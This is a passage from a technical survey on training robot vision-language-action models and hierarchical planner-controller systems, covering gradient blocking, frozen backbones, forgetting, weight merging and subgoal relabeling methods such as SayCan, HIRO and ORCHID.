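A stop-gradient alone would not be enough, because it keeps all information about movement errors out of the backbone. Without the action tokens, the backbone would learn nothing about control, much as if it were frozen. Driess and colleagues tested a frozen backbone on putting objects in a drawer and on folding shirts, and reported 0 percent performance. Training on web images does little to make a VLM encode details such as the exact angle of a drawer handle. To predict the action tokens, the backbone must encode whatever determines the movement, and the expert can then use that information.

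The robot doesn't need the tokens after training. π0-FAST, an earlier model that acts by generating tokens one at a time, takes about 750 milliseconds to produce one second of movement. The insulated model is much faster because it uses its action expert instead.

### Results with and without the stop-gradient

The drawer task tested both instruction following and precision. The robot had to pick out the named objects and open a kitchen drawer, in scenes that were not in its training data. The insulated model did best. Most of the other models often failed to open the drawer, and π0 and a jointly trained version without the stop-gradient also had trouble following the instructions.

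The insulated model again did best at clearing a table. The jointly trained model also did well when its training data came from a single type of robot, but it completed less of the task when the data came from many types. π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach a similar level, and π0-FAST took twice as long to clear the table. Training with both kinds of action takes about 20 percent more computation, which is small compared with the saving in steps.

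Results were closer on a set of tabletop tasks with a standard research arm, where the insulated model scored 0.55, π0 0.49 and π0-FAST 0.45, each with an uncertainty of 0.09. In the LIBERO simulation, the insulated model set records on two groups of tasks but scored only 85.8 percent on the long tasks, compared with 94.5 percent for OpenVLA-OFT.

The experiments also help to separate the effect of the stop-gradient from the effects of the other changes. When Driess and colleagues mixed image-and-text data into joint training, the robot followed instructions well even without a stop-gradient. That data also mattered most for handling new objects. Another comparison supports the explanation that random new weights cause the damage. One model generated continuous actions with the backbone's own weights, so it needed only small new input and output layers. It followed instructions better than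 π0, which has a whole new expert. The insulated model still ignored instructions at times, and Driess and colleagues suspect that its training data makes the right action too easy to guess from the images alone.

### Which part of the backbone has to change

In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse a VLM performs as a robot controller when part of it is frozen. They turned several VLMs into controllers by adding one trainable input token and a small network that converts the token's final vector into actions. These additions made up less than 1 percent of the weights. They trained each controller twice, once with all weights trainable and once with the image encoder frozen.

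The table shows two simulated tests. Calvin counts how many tasks in a row the robot completes, up to five. SimplerEnv measures success at four tabletop tasks.

| VLM | Calvin, all trained | Calvin, encoder frozen | SimplerEnv, all trained | SimplerEnv, encoder frozen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion weights | 3.86 | 2.86 | 48.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion weights | 4.06 | 2.82 | 46.8% | 25.5% |
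| PaliGemma, 3 billion weights | 3.51 | 0.50 | 55.3% | 13.3% |

The number of trainable weights doesn't explain the losses. The larger Qwen model still had 7.6 billion trainable weights with its encoder frozen, but it did much worse than the fully trained smaller one. Freezing the table of word vectors made little difference. PaliGemma, which is also the VLM inside π0, lost the most. This fits the total failure that Driess and colleagues saw when they froze the whole backbone.

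A frozen encoder might fail only because simulated pictures look different from the photographs it learned from. To test this, Zhang and colleagues first trained another VLM, Qwen3-VL-4B, to predict FAST action tokens from real photographs of a robot at work. They then froze the encoder and trained the controller as before. Success on SimplerEnv rose from 27.6 to 45.7 percent. When only the language part changed during the first stage, success was 28.0 percent, so training on real images helped little unless the encoder itself learned from actions. This agrees with the explanation for knowledge insulation, since action tokens put information about control into the pretrained network in both cases. Zhang and colleagues ran all their tests in simulation.

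Pretraining still mattered a great deal, because controllers trained from scratch failed on both benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues tried seven ways of training a VLM on robot-related questions, such as pointing at targets and estimating depth, before turning it into a controller. None produced a better controller than the original VLM, though one raised the VLM's score at pointing by about 20 percent. This is a case of objective mismatch, because the VLM improved at a task it was trained on without improving the controller.

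### What robot training erases

Changing the backbone's weights weakens some of its abilities more than others. In *TwinBrainVLA*, Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026) tested VLMs on general visual questions before and after robot training. On POPE, a test of whether a model can tell if a given object is in a picture, Qwen3-VL-4B's score fell from 88.87 percent to 0.04 percent. Mixing in one ordinary visual question for each robot example did not prevent the decline.

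POPE's questions have yes-or-no answers, so random guessing would score about 50 percent. A score of 0.04 percent suggests that the model stopped giving usable answers, or gave the same answer every time. Robot training rewards only correct actions, so it does nothing to preserve the model's text output. Studies of VLMs have shown that a network can encode a fact and still fail to report it, so the low score doesn't show that the model can no longer detect the objects.

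To solve this, Yu and colleagues kept two copies of the VLM, freezing one and training the other for control. In each layer, the trained copy can attend to the frozen copy's keys and values through a stop-gradient. With Qwen3-VL-4B, this design succeeded in 64.5 percent of SimplerEnv trials, compared with 55.2 percent for a single trained VLM. When both copies were trained, success was 58.8 percent, so the added size explains only part of the gain. On a real arm, the design picked up blocks of a new color in 15 of 30 trials, compared with 9 of 30 for the single VLM. However, the robot has to run two VLMs at once.

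*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) seems to contradict these findings. It reports how far robot models' success on each of ten LIBERO tasks fell as they learned later ones in sequence. While learning a new task, the models also trained on stored samples from earlier tasks, a method called experience replay. With about 20 percent of the old data stored, Nvidia's pretrained GR00T N1.5 lost an average of 3 percentage points, whereas a small model trained from scratch lost 25.

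The resistance depends on that review. The table gives the average fall in success on earlier tasks, in percentage points, so a negative number means the model improved.

| Model and tasks | With stored samples | Without stored samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| π0, object tasks | −0.7 | 69.6 |
| π0, long tasks | −7.0 | 56.2 |
| GR00T N1.5, object tasks | 0.4 | 75.2 |
| GR00T N1.5, long tasks | 8.2 | 75.8 |

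Most of the apparent conflict arises because the tests measured different abilities. TwinBrainVLA's tests measured whether a VLM could still answer questions in words after it learned to control a robot. The LIBERO tests measured whether a robot could still do old tasks after learning new ones. In both settings, the models forgot heavily when they trained only on the new material.

Results still conflict on how well reviewing old material works. A small store of recordings protected robot skills, but an equal share of visual questions did not protect question answering. One possible reason is that 1,000 samples cover a single robot task fairly well, while no practical set of questions covers everything a VLM learned from the web. Driess and colleagues found that image-and-text data helped, but they measured whether the robot went for the named object. A model could keep that ability and still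 be unable to answer a question about the object.

The LIBERO study also located some of the loss by swapping parts between versions of π0. Pairing an older action head with a newer backbone hurt performance more than pairing a newer head with the older backbone. The older head still contained the skill, but the vectors it received had changed. The same kind of mismatch appears when a builder joins an encoder to a controller from another training run. π0 also recovered the skills quickly, returning to its best earlier success after 6 to 11 percent of the original training steps, while the small model needed 33 to 187 percent.

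### Training apart and then together

A builder can protect the backbone from a randomly initialized controller by training the controller before letting its errors reach the backbone. *DIAL* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) does this with a VLM planner and a smaller controller that generates actions by flow matching. The planner predicts what the camera will show a short time later, typically after 16 actions. It outputs the prediction as 64 vectors, which should match what the VLM's own image encoder would produce from the future image.

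During the warm-up, the two modules train separately. The planner minimizes

$$L_{\text{world}} = \lVert x_t - \mathrm{Enc}(o_{t+H}) \rVert^2,$$

where $x_t$ is its prediction and $\mathrm{Enc}(o_{t+H})$ is the encoding of the image $H$ steps later. Meanwhile, the controller learns to produce actions from the current image and the true future encoding, taken from the recording. It therefore learns from perfect subgoals.

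In the second stage, the controller receives the planner's predictions instead. These contain errors that were absent from its first-stage inputs, so without further training there would be a distribution mismatch. The two modules therefore train together on $L_{\text{world}} + L_{\text{fm}}$, where $L_{\text{fm}}$ is the controller's flow-matching loss. The controller can adapt to imperfect predictions, and its gradient passes back through $x_t$ into the planner, which can learn to make predictions that are more useful to the controller. $L_{\text{world}}$ keeps the predictions close to real future images, so the vectors can't easily turn into an arbitrary code.

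Chen and colleagues tested the warm-up on a humanoid robot that picked up objects and poured drinks. Removing the warm-up lowered average success from 77.5 to 57.5 percent, and from 58.3 to 30.0 percent with new objects or unfamiliar clutter. They explain that without it, the controller fits itself to noise before the planner has learned to make coherent predictions. The comparison removes only the warm-up, so it doesn't measure how much the joint stage adds.

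DIAL's image encoder stays frozen in both stages, which seems to conflict with the results from VLM4VLA. Even so, DIAL succeeded in 70.2 percent of trials on 24 simulated tabletop tasks, compared with 55.0 percent for the next best method. This is probably because DIAL's controller has many trainable layers that work directly on the encoder's image vectors, whereas in VLM4VLA everything about the scene had to reach a small output network through one vector. The frozen encoder also gives the planner a fixed target. If the encoder could change, training could lower $L_{\text{world}}$ by making the encoder produce similar vectors for all images.

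In Chen and colleagues' other tests, freezing the backbone didn't always cause total failure. With 100 recordings per task, a completely frozen VLM with a large separate action expert succeeded in 21.8 percent of trials. Training the VLM's language part as well raised this to 30.6 percent, and DIAL reached 58.3 percent.

### Joint training after the expert has learned

The case for blocking gradients is weaker when the action expert is already competent. In *When to Switch*, Yu, Kim and colleagues (October 2026) compared frozen and joint training in this case. They started with a version of π0.5 already trained on large amounts of robot data and on VLABench, the simulated benchmark used for testing. They then trained it to carry out 20 actions per run instead of 5, and added small parts that predict when the robot will switch from one movement to the next, such as from reaching to grasping.

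| | Backbone frozen | Joint training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average success | 33.0% | 38.9% |
| Success on the instruction tests | 21.0% | 31.0% |
| Success with changed textures | 34.8% | 46.6% |
| Trainable weights | 0.8 billion | 3.7 billion |
| Training time on four graphics cards | 36 hours | 96 hours |
| Peak memory per card | 18 GB | 40 GB |

The gap in average success is probably not due to chance, because three runs with the backbone frozen came within a point of each other, although Yu and colleagues give only one result for joint training. The largest gains were on the tests that depend most on the VLM, which is the opposite of what a damaged backbone would produce.

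The starting point explains why this result differs from the 0 percent in the knowledge insulation study. This backbone had already learned to encode what an action expert needs, so freezing it was workable. The expert's weights were no longer random, so its gradients contained useful information. The new connections into the expert also started at zero, so they did not affect its output until training changed them. But joint training took 2.7 times as long, and a builder with small graphics cards might reasonably accept the lower success rate.

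### Restoring lost abilities by merging weights

A builder who already has a trained VLA may be able to recover its language ability without repeating the robot training. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues, 2026) does this by combining the VLA's weights with those of the VLM it came from. For each layer, the method subtracts the VLM's weights from the VLA's. The difference, $\Delta$, is the change that robot training made to that layer.

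The simplest merger would add a fixed fraction of $\Delta$ back to the VLM. Aissi and colleagues instead split $\Delta$ into components by singular value decomposition, a standard method that writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns in order of strength. Each component gets its own coefficient:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{VLM}} + \sum_k \alpha_k\, \sigma_k u_k v_k^{\top}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha_k \le 1.$$

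Here $\sigma_k$ is the strength of component $k$, and $u_k v_k^{\top}$ is its pattern. The layer is the same as the original VLM's when every $\alpha_k$ is 0 and the same as the VLA's when every $\alpha_k$ is 1. Training adjusts only the coefficients $\alpha_k$, which number about 380,000 for a backbone of about 3 billion weights. The loss rewards good image descriptions and accurate actions, and it penalizes outputs that differ too much from those of either original model.

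The last column of the table averages three groups of LIBERO tasks.

| Model | Overlap with correct captions (ROUGE) | Visual questions answered correctly | Robot success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PaliGemma, the original VLM | 33.6 | 53.8% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 9.4 | 8.2% | 91.3% |
| π0.5 merged, one coefficient per layer | 28.1 | 38.2% | 4.3% |
| π0.5 merged, one coefficient per component | 29.5 | 48.7% | 90.2% |
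| π0-FAST | 1.2 | 9.9% | 80.0% |
| π0-FAST merged, weights averaged equally | 8.3 | 21.7% | 0% |
| π0-FAST merged, one coefficient per component | 18.6 | 28.9% | 71.4% |

Merging by component restored most of π0.5's language ability with almost no loss of robot success. It worked less well for π0-FAST, which produces actions with the same part of the network that produces words. Before merging, π0.5 answered only 8.2 percent of the questions correctly, even though it had been trained on text as well as actions. This agrees with TwinBrainVLA's finding that mixed data is not enough to preserve language ability.

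Uniform averaging failed badly. Even a weighted average of 90 percent π0-FAST and 10 percent VLM succeeded at only 12 percent of the robot tasks. Robot skill seems to depend on many small changes. When Aissi and colleagues kept only the 16 strongest components in each layer of π0.5, the robot never succeeded. With 256 components it succeeded 64 percent of the time, and it needed about 1,000 components to exceed 90 percent.

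The method requires a VLM and a VLA with the same backbone design. Aissi and colleagues tested it only in simulation, and they fitted the coefficients on data from the same benchmark as the robot tests. Restoring the language ability did not make the robot more successful at these tasks. The method is most useful when one network has to plan or explain as well as act. If the agent has a separate planner, the controller may never need to answer questions, and the builder can then skip this step.

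### Choosing a scheme

The choice depends mainly on whether the backbone has already learned from robot actions and whether the network attached to it still has random weights. Training with a frozen backbone first is worthwhile because it takes little compute and shows how much the backbone already encodes. After any training that changes the backbone, the builder should check separately whether the robot follows instructions, whether it can still do its earlier tasks and, if the agent needs to answer questions, whether the network still can.

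| Situation | Scheme to try | Main cost or risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A new action expert on a VLM that has never trained on robot actions | Joint training with a stop-gradient, action tokens for the backbone, and some image-and-text data | About 20% more computation per step, and robot recordings converted to tokens |
| A trained action expert on a backbone that already knows robot data | Joint training without a stop-gradient | More than twice the time and memory of freezing the backbone |
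| The same pair of networks, with limited hardware | Freeze the backbone and train the expert | Lower success, especially when instructions or appearances change |
| A planner and a controller connected by a learned vector | Separate warm-up, then joint training | Two stages, and a fixed encoder to define the vector |
| A planner that sends words, or whose weights the builder can't change | Train the controller apart, then test it on the planner's real output | The controller's errors can't reach the planner as gradients |
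| A robot that keeps learning new tasks | Joint training with stored samples from every earlier task | Storage, and heavy forgetting if the samples are missing |
| One network that must act and also answer questions | Keep a frozen copy beside the trained one | Two large networks to run |
| A finished VLA that has lost its language | Merge it with its original VLM, component by component | Needs matching backbones, and has no test on real robots |

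## Matching the planner's subgoals to what the controller can do

A subgoal can make sense for the task and still be beyond the controller's abilities. Joint training can correct this when the planner passes a learned vector, as in DIAL, because gradients from the controller's errors reach the planner. A planner that writes its subgoals as sentences needs another source of information about what the controller can do.

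### Multiplying usefulness by the chance of success

The simplest source is a critic that estimates how likely the controller is to succeed. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) used one in SayCan, a system for a mobile kitchen robot at Google. The robot had a fixed list of skills, each with a short description such as "pick up the sponge". The critic received the camera image and a description, and estimated the chance that the skill would work in that situation. Ahn and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Without discounting, the expected reward equals the probability of success.

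The planner was a large language model, but it did not write plans freely. The system computed the probability that the model would continue the user's instruction $i$ with each skill description $\ell$. It then chose the skill with the highest product

$$p(\ell \mid i)\; p(c \mid s, \ell),$$

where $c$ means that the skill succeeds from the current state $s$. The product assumes that a skill that succeeds helps with the task with probability $p(\ell \mid i)$, and that a skill that fails never helps. After the robot tried the skill, the system added its description to the prompt and scored every skill again. It stopped when "done" had the highest score.

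Suppose a user asks the robot to throw away the paper cup while the robot is on the other side of the room. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

| Skill | Language model's probability | Chance of success | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "pick up the paper cup" | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| "go to the table" | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| "go to the trash can" | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

The language model gives the highest probability to picking up the cup, but the critic gives that skill almost no chance of success because no cup is within reach. The robot goes to the table instead. Once it arrives, the chance of picking up the cup might rise to 0.80, and the robot would then choose that skill.

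Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, where three people judged each plan. The plan was right 84 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent when the system ignored the critic. The critic helped most with 11 instructions that depended on the robot's situation, such as putting a can on the counter when the robot might already be holding it. SayCan planned 7 of these correctly, compared with 2 for the language model alone. On 15 instructions that spelled out what to do, the critic made no difference.

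The method depends heavily on the critic's accuracy. If the critic wrongly gave the distant cup a 0.60 chance, the product would be 0.36, and the robot would close its gripper on air. The system would then add "pick up the paper cup" to the prompt anyway, and the language model would continue as if the robot had the cup. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that SayCan can't easily react when a skill fails despite a high estimate. They attribute 35 percent of the errors to the critic and 65 percent to the language model, which often ended long tasks too early.

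The critic's estimate can also describe the wrong controller. Skills trained by imitation worked better than skills trained by reinforcement learning, but only reinforcement learning produced a critic. So when an imitation-trained skill moved the arm, the estimate was for a different policy.

Even a perfect critic can only choose among the skills the robot has. When Ahn and colleagues added skills for opening and closing drawers, SayCan planned all 21 test requests correctly but completed only 33 percent of them, because the arm failed to perform the movements. In a real office kitchen, 81 percent of the plans were correct and the robot carried out 60 percent of the requests. The product also applies only to the next skill, so the system can choose an easy step that makes a later one impossible.

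Gao and colleagues apply the same idea to images in DreamCan, which removes the need for a list of named skills. DreamCan selects subgoal images for both reachability and progress toward the goal. Success on the long LIBERO tasks fell from 91.2 percent to 78.0 percent when the selection left out reachability, and to 74.2 percent when it left out progress. Both rates were lower than with no planner.

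However, DreamCan learns reachability from recorded videos, not from the controller's own attempts, so it assumes that the controller can do roughly what the recordings show. The builder has to run a particular controller to find out what it can do.

### The moving target

If the controller is still learning while it runs, the planner's experience goes out of date. Suppose the planner gives a walking robot a subgoal of 4 meters forward, and the untrained controller moves it only 2. The planner records that a 4-meter subgoal moves the robot 2 meters. After the controller improves and covers the full 4 meters, that record is wrong, but the planner still trains on it and may learn to set a subgoal of 8 meters when it needs the robot to move 4.

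The controller has a similar problem. As the planner changes, it sends subgoals the controller has not practiced (a distribution mismatch). Jordan and Jacobs's pole-balancing critic went out of date for the same reason the planner does here.

A builder can avoid false records by training the planner only on the latest attempts. This is called on-policy learning, and it needs many more attempts than off-policy learning, which reuses old ones. Many attempts are hard to collect on a robot, so researchers looked for ways to correct the old records so the planner could still learn from them.

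An early approach was to learn only from the records that were already true. *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1993) divided a maze into four regions, each region into four more, and so on down to single squares. At each level, a "manager" for the region sent the level below a command to move north, south, east or west, or to search where it was. These managers were tables of numbers, not neural networks.

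Two of their rules still matter for agents made of networks. First, a lower level earns its reward for carrying out the command, even if the command was a mistake, and earns nothing for disobeying, even if it reaches the goal that way. The lower levels can therefore become competent before the agent has ever solved the task. Second, a manager updates its estimates only when every level below did what it was told, because a command that wasn't carried out gives no evidence about where it leads.

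The second rule discards a lot of early experience. In a maze of 32 by 32 squares, the feudal system was slower at first than ordinary reinforcement learning, then learned to reach the goal much faster. When Dayan and Hinton moved the goal, the system was slow to stop searching the old location but then explored efficiently, because it had already learned how to get from any region to any other. They warn that they made little effort to tune either system. The method also needs a natural way to divide the task, and it makes each level practice every command it might receive, including useless ones.

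### Relabeling old subgoals

Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, kept the failed attempts and corrected the subgoals attached to them. They tested their method, HIRO, on a simulated four-legged robot called an ant. Every $c$ steps, HIRO's planner outputs a subgoal $g_t$, which is the change it calls for in the robot's position and joint angles. The controller's reward is

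$$-\lVert s_t + g_t - s_{t+1} \rVert,$$

the negative distance between the state it should reach and the state it is in after the next step. The controller can learn from this reward immediately, even if the robot has never come near the goal of the whole task.

Before the planner trains on an old record, HIRO replaces the subgoal with one that would make the current controller behave as the old controller did. It chooses the candidate $\tilde g$ that maximizes

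$$-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=t}^{t+c-1} \lVert a_i - \mu(s_i, \tilde g_i) \rVert^2,$$

where $a_i$ is a recorded action, $\mu$ is the current controller, and $\tilde g_i$ is the part of the subgoal that remains at step $i$. The controller explores by adding random noise to its actions, so this sum measures how probable the recorded actions would be under the new subgoal. HIRO tries ten candidates: the original subgoal, the change that actually happened, and eight random variations on that change.

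The robot in the earlier example received a subgoal of 4 meters and moved 2, in two steps of 1 meter. If the current controller always covers half the remaining distance in one step, it would move 2 meters in its first step toward the same subgoal. From the recorded position after the first step, 3 meters would remain, so it would move 1.5.

| Candidate subgoal | What the current controller would do | Sum of squared differences from 1 and 1 |
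| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 m, the original | 2 m, then 1.5 m | 1.25 |
| 2 m, the distance covered | 1 m, then 0.5 m | 0.25 |
| 2.5 m, a random variation | 1.25 m, then 0.75 m | 0.125 |

HIRO would store 2.5 meters because that subgoal comes closest to reproducing the old actions. It would leave the recorded states and task rewards unchanged.

A more standard correction keeps the original subgoal and weights each record by how much more or less likely its actions have become under the current controller. Nachum and colleagues tried this, but the weights varied too much to be useful. If the current controller is half as likely as the old one to take each of ten actions, the weight is $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.001. A few records then dominate training, and most have almost no effect.

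With HIRO, the ant reached the end of a maze in 99 percent of trials. It succeeded in 92 percent when it had to push a block out of the way, and in 66 percent when it had to push a block into a gap and walk across. A single network without a planner made almost no progress. Relabeling explains only part of this difference, because a version that trained on the old records unchanged did quite well on the easier tasks and was clearly worse only on the two tasks with blocks.

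Nachum and colleagues also tried training the controller first and then freezing it, so that it didn't change while the planner learned. This worked better than HIRO when the ant only had to collect apples and avoid bombs, but worse on the harder navigation tasks. Those tasks need different movements at different stages, and a controller that practices on random subgoals beforehand may never learn them. A builder can therefore freeze the controller if its practice already covers the movements the task needs.

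### Hindsight and subgoal tests

*Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and colleagues, 2017) used a simpler correction in its method, Hierarchical Actor-Critic. The method replaces the subgoal in each record with the state the robot reached. If the robot received a subgoal of 4 meters and moved 2, the record lists a subgoal of 2 meters. This replacement subgoal is called a hindsight action. The planner therefore learns as though the controller always reached its subgoals. The record stays true as the controller improves because it implies only that the robot can get from one state to the other within the allowed number of steps, $H$.

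The planner's reward must be equally independent of the controller. Levy and colleagues give the planner −1 for each subgoal until the robot reaches the final goal, and 0 when it does, regardless of the path taken. An untrained robot would rarely earn the 0, so they also copy the records and, in the copies, treat a state the robot did reach as the final goal. Every series of attempts then includes at least one success.

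Hindsight actions never contain subgoals that are too far for the robot to reach within $H$ steps, so the planner's critic has no data on these subgoals and may rate them highly by accident. Levy and colleagues therefore test about 30 percent of the subgoals. During a test, the controller acts without random exploration, and if it misses the subgoal, the planner receives a reward of $-H$.

When Levy and colleagues removed the tests, the planner always learned to set subgoals that the controller couldn't reach in time, and its critic gave those subgoals high values. Penalizing every missed subgoal, including those missed because of random exploration, also did much worse than the full method. They suggest that this penalty led the planner to set subgoals too close to the robot, so it needed a long series of them to move the robot far.

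The tests partly contradict the hindsight actions. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight* (2018), another account of the method, points out that a state may count as a good subgoal in one episode because the robot happened to reach it, but bring a penalty in a later one because the robot missed it. The critic averages these records, so if hindsight gives a subgoal a value of −2, and one record in ten is a failed test with a penalty of −5, the critic learns a value of −2.3. The planner therefore mildly prefers subgoals that the controller can already reach, and this preference fades as the controller improves.

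Levy and colleagues found that their method, Hierarchical Actor-Critic, clearly beat HIRO on three simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, moving an arm to a target and walking an ant to a target. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) later compared the ways of relabeling on an ant maze and found that HIRO's relabeling did better than relabeling in hindsight, and that both led to faster learning than no relabeling. The results are compatible because Levy and colleagues compared whole methods, and theirs also included the copied records with substitute goals, which help when rewards are rare.

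These methods are now mostly out of use. Their planners were small networks that received positions and joint angles directly from a simulator and trained for millions of steps. Current planners are more often large pretrained models that output sentences or images, usually trained on recorded demonstrations. Fixed recordings give the planner a target that doesn't change, but no information about which subgoals the controller can reach. Reinforcement learning could supply that information, but it is hard to apply to a diffusion model, whose many random steps make the gradient estimates very noisy.

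### Learning only from joint successes

*Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (Grislain, Kappel and colleagues, 2026) introduces ORCHID, a method that avoids reinforcement learning gradients by having the agent imitate its own successes. Its planner, a diffusion model, generates eight subgoal images at once from the first camera image and the instruction. The controller takes the current image and the next subgoal image and outputs eight actions. If the robot reaches the end of the plan without finishing the task, the planner generates a new plan from the current image.

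Training is a loop:

1. Train the planner and the controller separately on human demonstrations. On the Calvin benchmark, these are 150 recordings for each of 34 tasks.
2. Run the agent up to five times from each starting situation, and keep the first attempt that completes the task.
3. Add up to 150 of these successes per task to the training data, and retrain both networks from scratch.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new networks.

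ORCHID keeps an attempt for training only if the planner's images and the controller's actions completed the task together. The planner trains on images of states that the controller actually passed through. This is similar to using hindsight actions, except that ORCHID leaves out failed attempts. The controller trains on actions that worked while it was following the planner's images. No gradients pass between the networks, and the only feedback is whether the task succeeded.

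The table gives averages over 1,000 of Calvin's five-task series.

| Training | Tasks completed in a row | All five completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human demonstrations only | 2.69 | 29.2% |
| After one round | 3.64 | 54.0% |
| After two rounds | 4.05 | 64.1% |
| After three rounds | 4.28 | 71.3% |
| After four rounds, with longer training | 4.52 | 77.7% |
| FLOWER, a pretrained VLA | 4.35 | 74.9% |

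FLOWER has 950 million weights and ORCHID's two networks have 450 million in total. The comparison is unequal because FLOWER learned from web data and 250,000 robot recordings before it trained on Calvin, while ORCHID started from random weights and collected about 20,000 extra recordings by practicing in the simulator. Still, the result shows that practice on the task can make up for a lack of pretraining, at least where practice is easy to get.

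The results depended heavily on the starting situations. Two thirds of the new recordings began where an earlier one had ended, with a new instruction, and the rest began from the simulator's standard positions. Grislain and colleagues tested this mix with a version of ORCHID that needs less compute and fine-tunes the existing networks on the new successes alone. One round with the mix raised the average to 3.52 tasks. When every attempt began from the standard positions, the average fell to 2.50, lower than before the fine-tuning. The robot became better at the first task in a series but completed all five only 15.1 percent of the time. After a couple of tasks, the drawer and the blocks were in positions that its practice had never included.

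The loop also needs some successes at the start. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1 - (1-p)^K$. With five attempts, this is 56 percent when $p$ is 0.15 but 5 percent when $p$ is 0.01. Grislain and colleagues started with only ten demonstrations per task in a simpler simulation with three blocks. Average success rose from 15.6 to 72.6 percent over ten rounds, but stacking, which started near zero, never improved.

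All these experiments ran in simulation, where software can check directly whether a task succeeded. On a real robot, a person or a VLM would have to judge each attempt, and any failure misjudged as a success would become training data for both networks.

### Measuring whether the controller reaches its subgoals

To check whether the two networks were really adapting to each other, Grislain and colleagues defined a reachability error. For a plan of $M$ subgoal images $\hat o_1, \ldots, \hat o_M$, it is

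$$\mathcal{E} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} d\big(o_i, \hat o_i\big)\right],$$

where $o_i$ is the camera image when the controller has finished pursuing subgoal $i$, and $d$ is a distance between images. A low error means that the robot ended up where the planner's images put it. No single distance is ideal, since a change in a few important pixels can matter more than a change in many others. They therefore measured it in three ways: on the raw pixels, on the vectors of the DINOv2 encoder, and on those of R3M, an encoder made for robots. All three errors fell in every round of ORCHID as the number of completed tasks rose.

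Each round also added training data, which could explain that pattern instead. Grislain and colleagues tested this with a swap experiment. They trained one planner and one controller on the human demonstrations, and another planner and controller on the same number of successes from the first round. Then they tried all four planner-controller pairs. The errors in the table were computed using DINOv2.

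| Planner trained on | Controller trained on | Tasks in a row | Error, all subgoals | Error, last subgoal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstrations | Demonstrations | 2.69 | 7.80 | 9.37 |
| Successes | Demonstrations | 2.45 | 7.47 | 8.60 |
| Demonstrations | Successes | 2.86 | 7.94 | 8.95 |
| Successes | Successes | 2.89 | 7.87 | 8.01 |

Retraining only the planner made its subgoals easier to reach, but the robot completed fewer tasks. Grislain and colleagues attribute this to information missing from the subgoal images. Two attempts can look almost the same in an image while the gripper holds the block at different angles, and only one of those angles may allow the next step. The old controller had learned how to approach and grip objects from people's demonstrations. With the new planner's images, it could match the image without completing the task. They did not measure the grips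 directly, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

Reachable subgoals are therefore not enough. A planner could bring the reachability error close to zero by always generating the current image as its subgoal, which the controller can reach by staying still. Training a planner on reachability alone would be a clear case of objective mismatch, and the cautious subgoals in Levy and colleagues' experiment are a milder one. Reachability error is useful for diagnosing why an agent fails, but the builder still has to measure whether the agent completes its tasks.

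Retraining only the controller raised the average to 2.86, which is most of the total gain. To check whether the new controller was simply better, Grislain and colleagues tested both controllers on single tasks, using subgoal images taken from expert recordings. The old controller succeeded 90.0 percent of the time and the new one 87.6 percent, so the new controller was worse in general even though it worked better with the planners in the experiment.

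Grislain and colleagues conclude that the two networks adapt to each other. The last row of the table supports this, since the retrained pair did best on tasks and on the last subgoal. But the evidence is stronger for the controller than for the planner, because once the controller had changed, retraining the planner too added only 0.03 tasks.

The swap experiment also shows that adaptation was a small part of ORCHID's improvement. With equal data, the retrained pair averaged 2.89 tasks, while one round of the full method, which trains on the demonstrations and the successes together, averaged 3.64. The larger and more varied dataset probably accounts for most of the difference. Comparing the method with training on an equal number of extra human demonstrations would show how much the agent's own attempts contribute, but Grislain and colleagues did not have those demonstrations.

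### What a close fit costs

Networks that have adapted to each other are harder to replace. In the swap experiment, both planners had the same design and generated the same kind of images, yet putting the new planner in front of the old controller lowered performance by 0.24 tasks. An ordinary test of the interface would not have detected a problem.

By contrast, SayCan's language model could be replaced without changing the robot's skills. When Ahn and colleagues replaced FLAN with a stronger model, PaLM, the share of requests the robot completed rose from 61 to 74 percent. Neither the language model nor the skills had trained on the other's output, so the skills didn't depend on a particular language model. DreamCan also keeps its networks separate for this reason. The drawback in both systems is that the planner never learns from how the controller carries out its plans.

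ORCHID's later rounds suggest that a controller can gain much of the benefit of training with its own planner while losing less of its ability to follow expert subgoals. The controller that did worse on expert subgoals had trained only on the agent's own successes. After three rounds of training on both the demonstrations and the successes, the controller completed 91.2 percent of single tasks with expert subgoals, compared with 90.0 percent originally. With its own planner, and without the option of replanning partway through a task, it completed 92.1 percent, compared with 83.3 percent for the original pair under the same conditions. The planner's results therefore went from about 7 points below those with expert subgoals to about 1 point above. The extra data may also have helped, so these results don't prove that keeping the demonstrations prevents the loss.

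A builder who expects to replace the planner should still keep the original demonstrations in every round and repeat the test with expert subgoals each time. If the score on that test falls while the whole agent improves, the controller is becoming specialized to one planner, and a new planner will probably need a round of practice with it for the agent to work as well as it did before. If nobody can retrain either network, a SayCan-style critic can filter out subgoals that are likely to fail, provided the critic learned from the controller that will carry them out.

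## Keeping the controller from exploiting another network's errors

SayCan's critic only chose among skills that were already trained, so a wrong estimate could lead to a bad choice but couldn't change how the robot performed each skill. The risk is greater when a builder trains the controller to maximize a score that another network predicts. Training then adjusts the controller's weights to raise that score, even where the prediction is wrong.

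### Why a search finds errors

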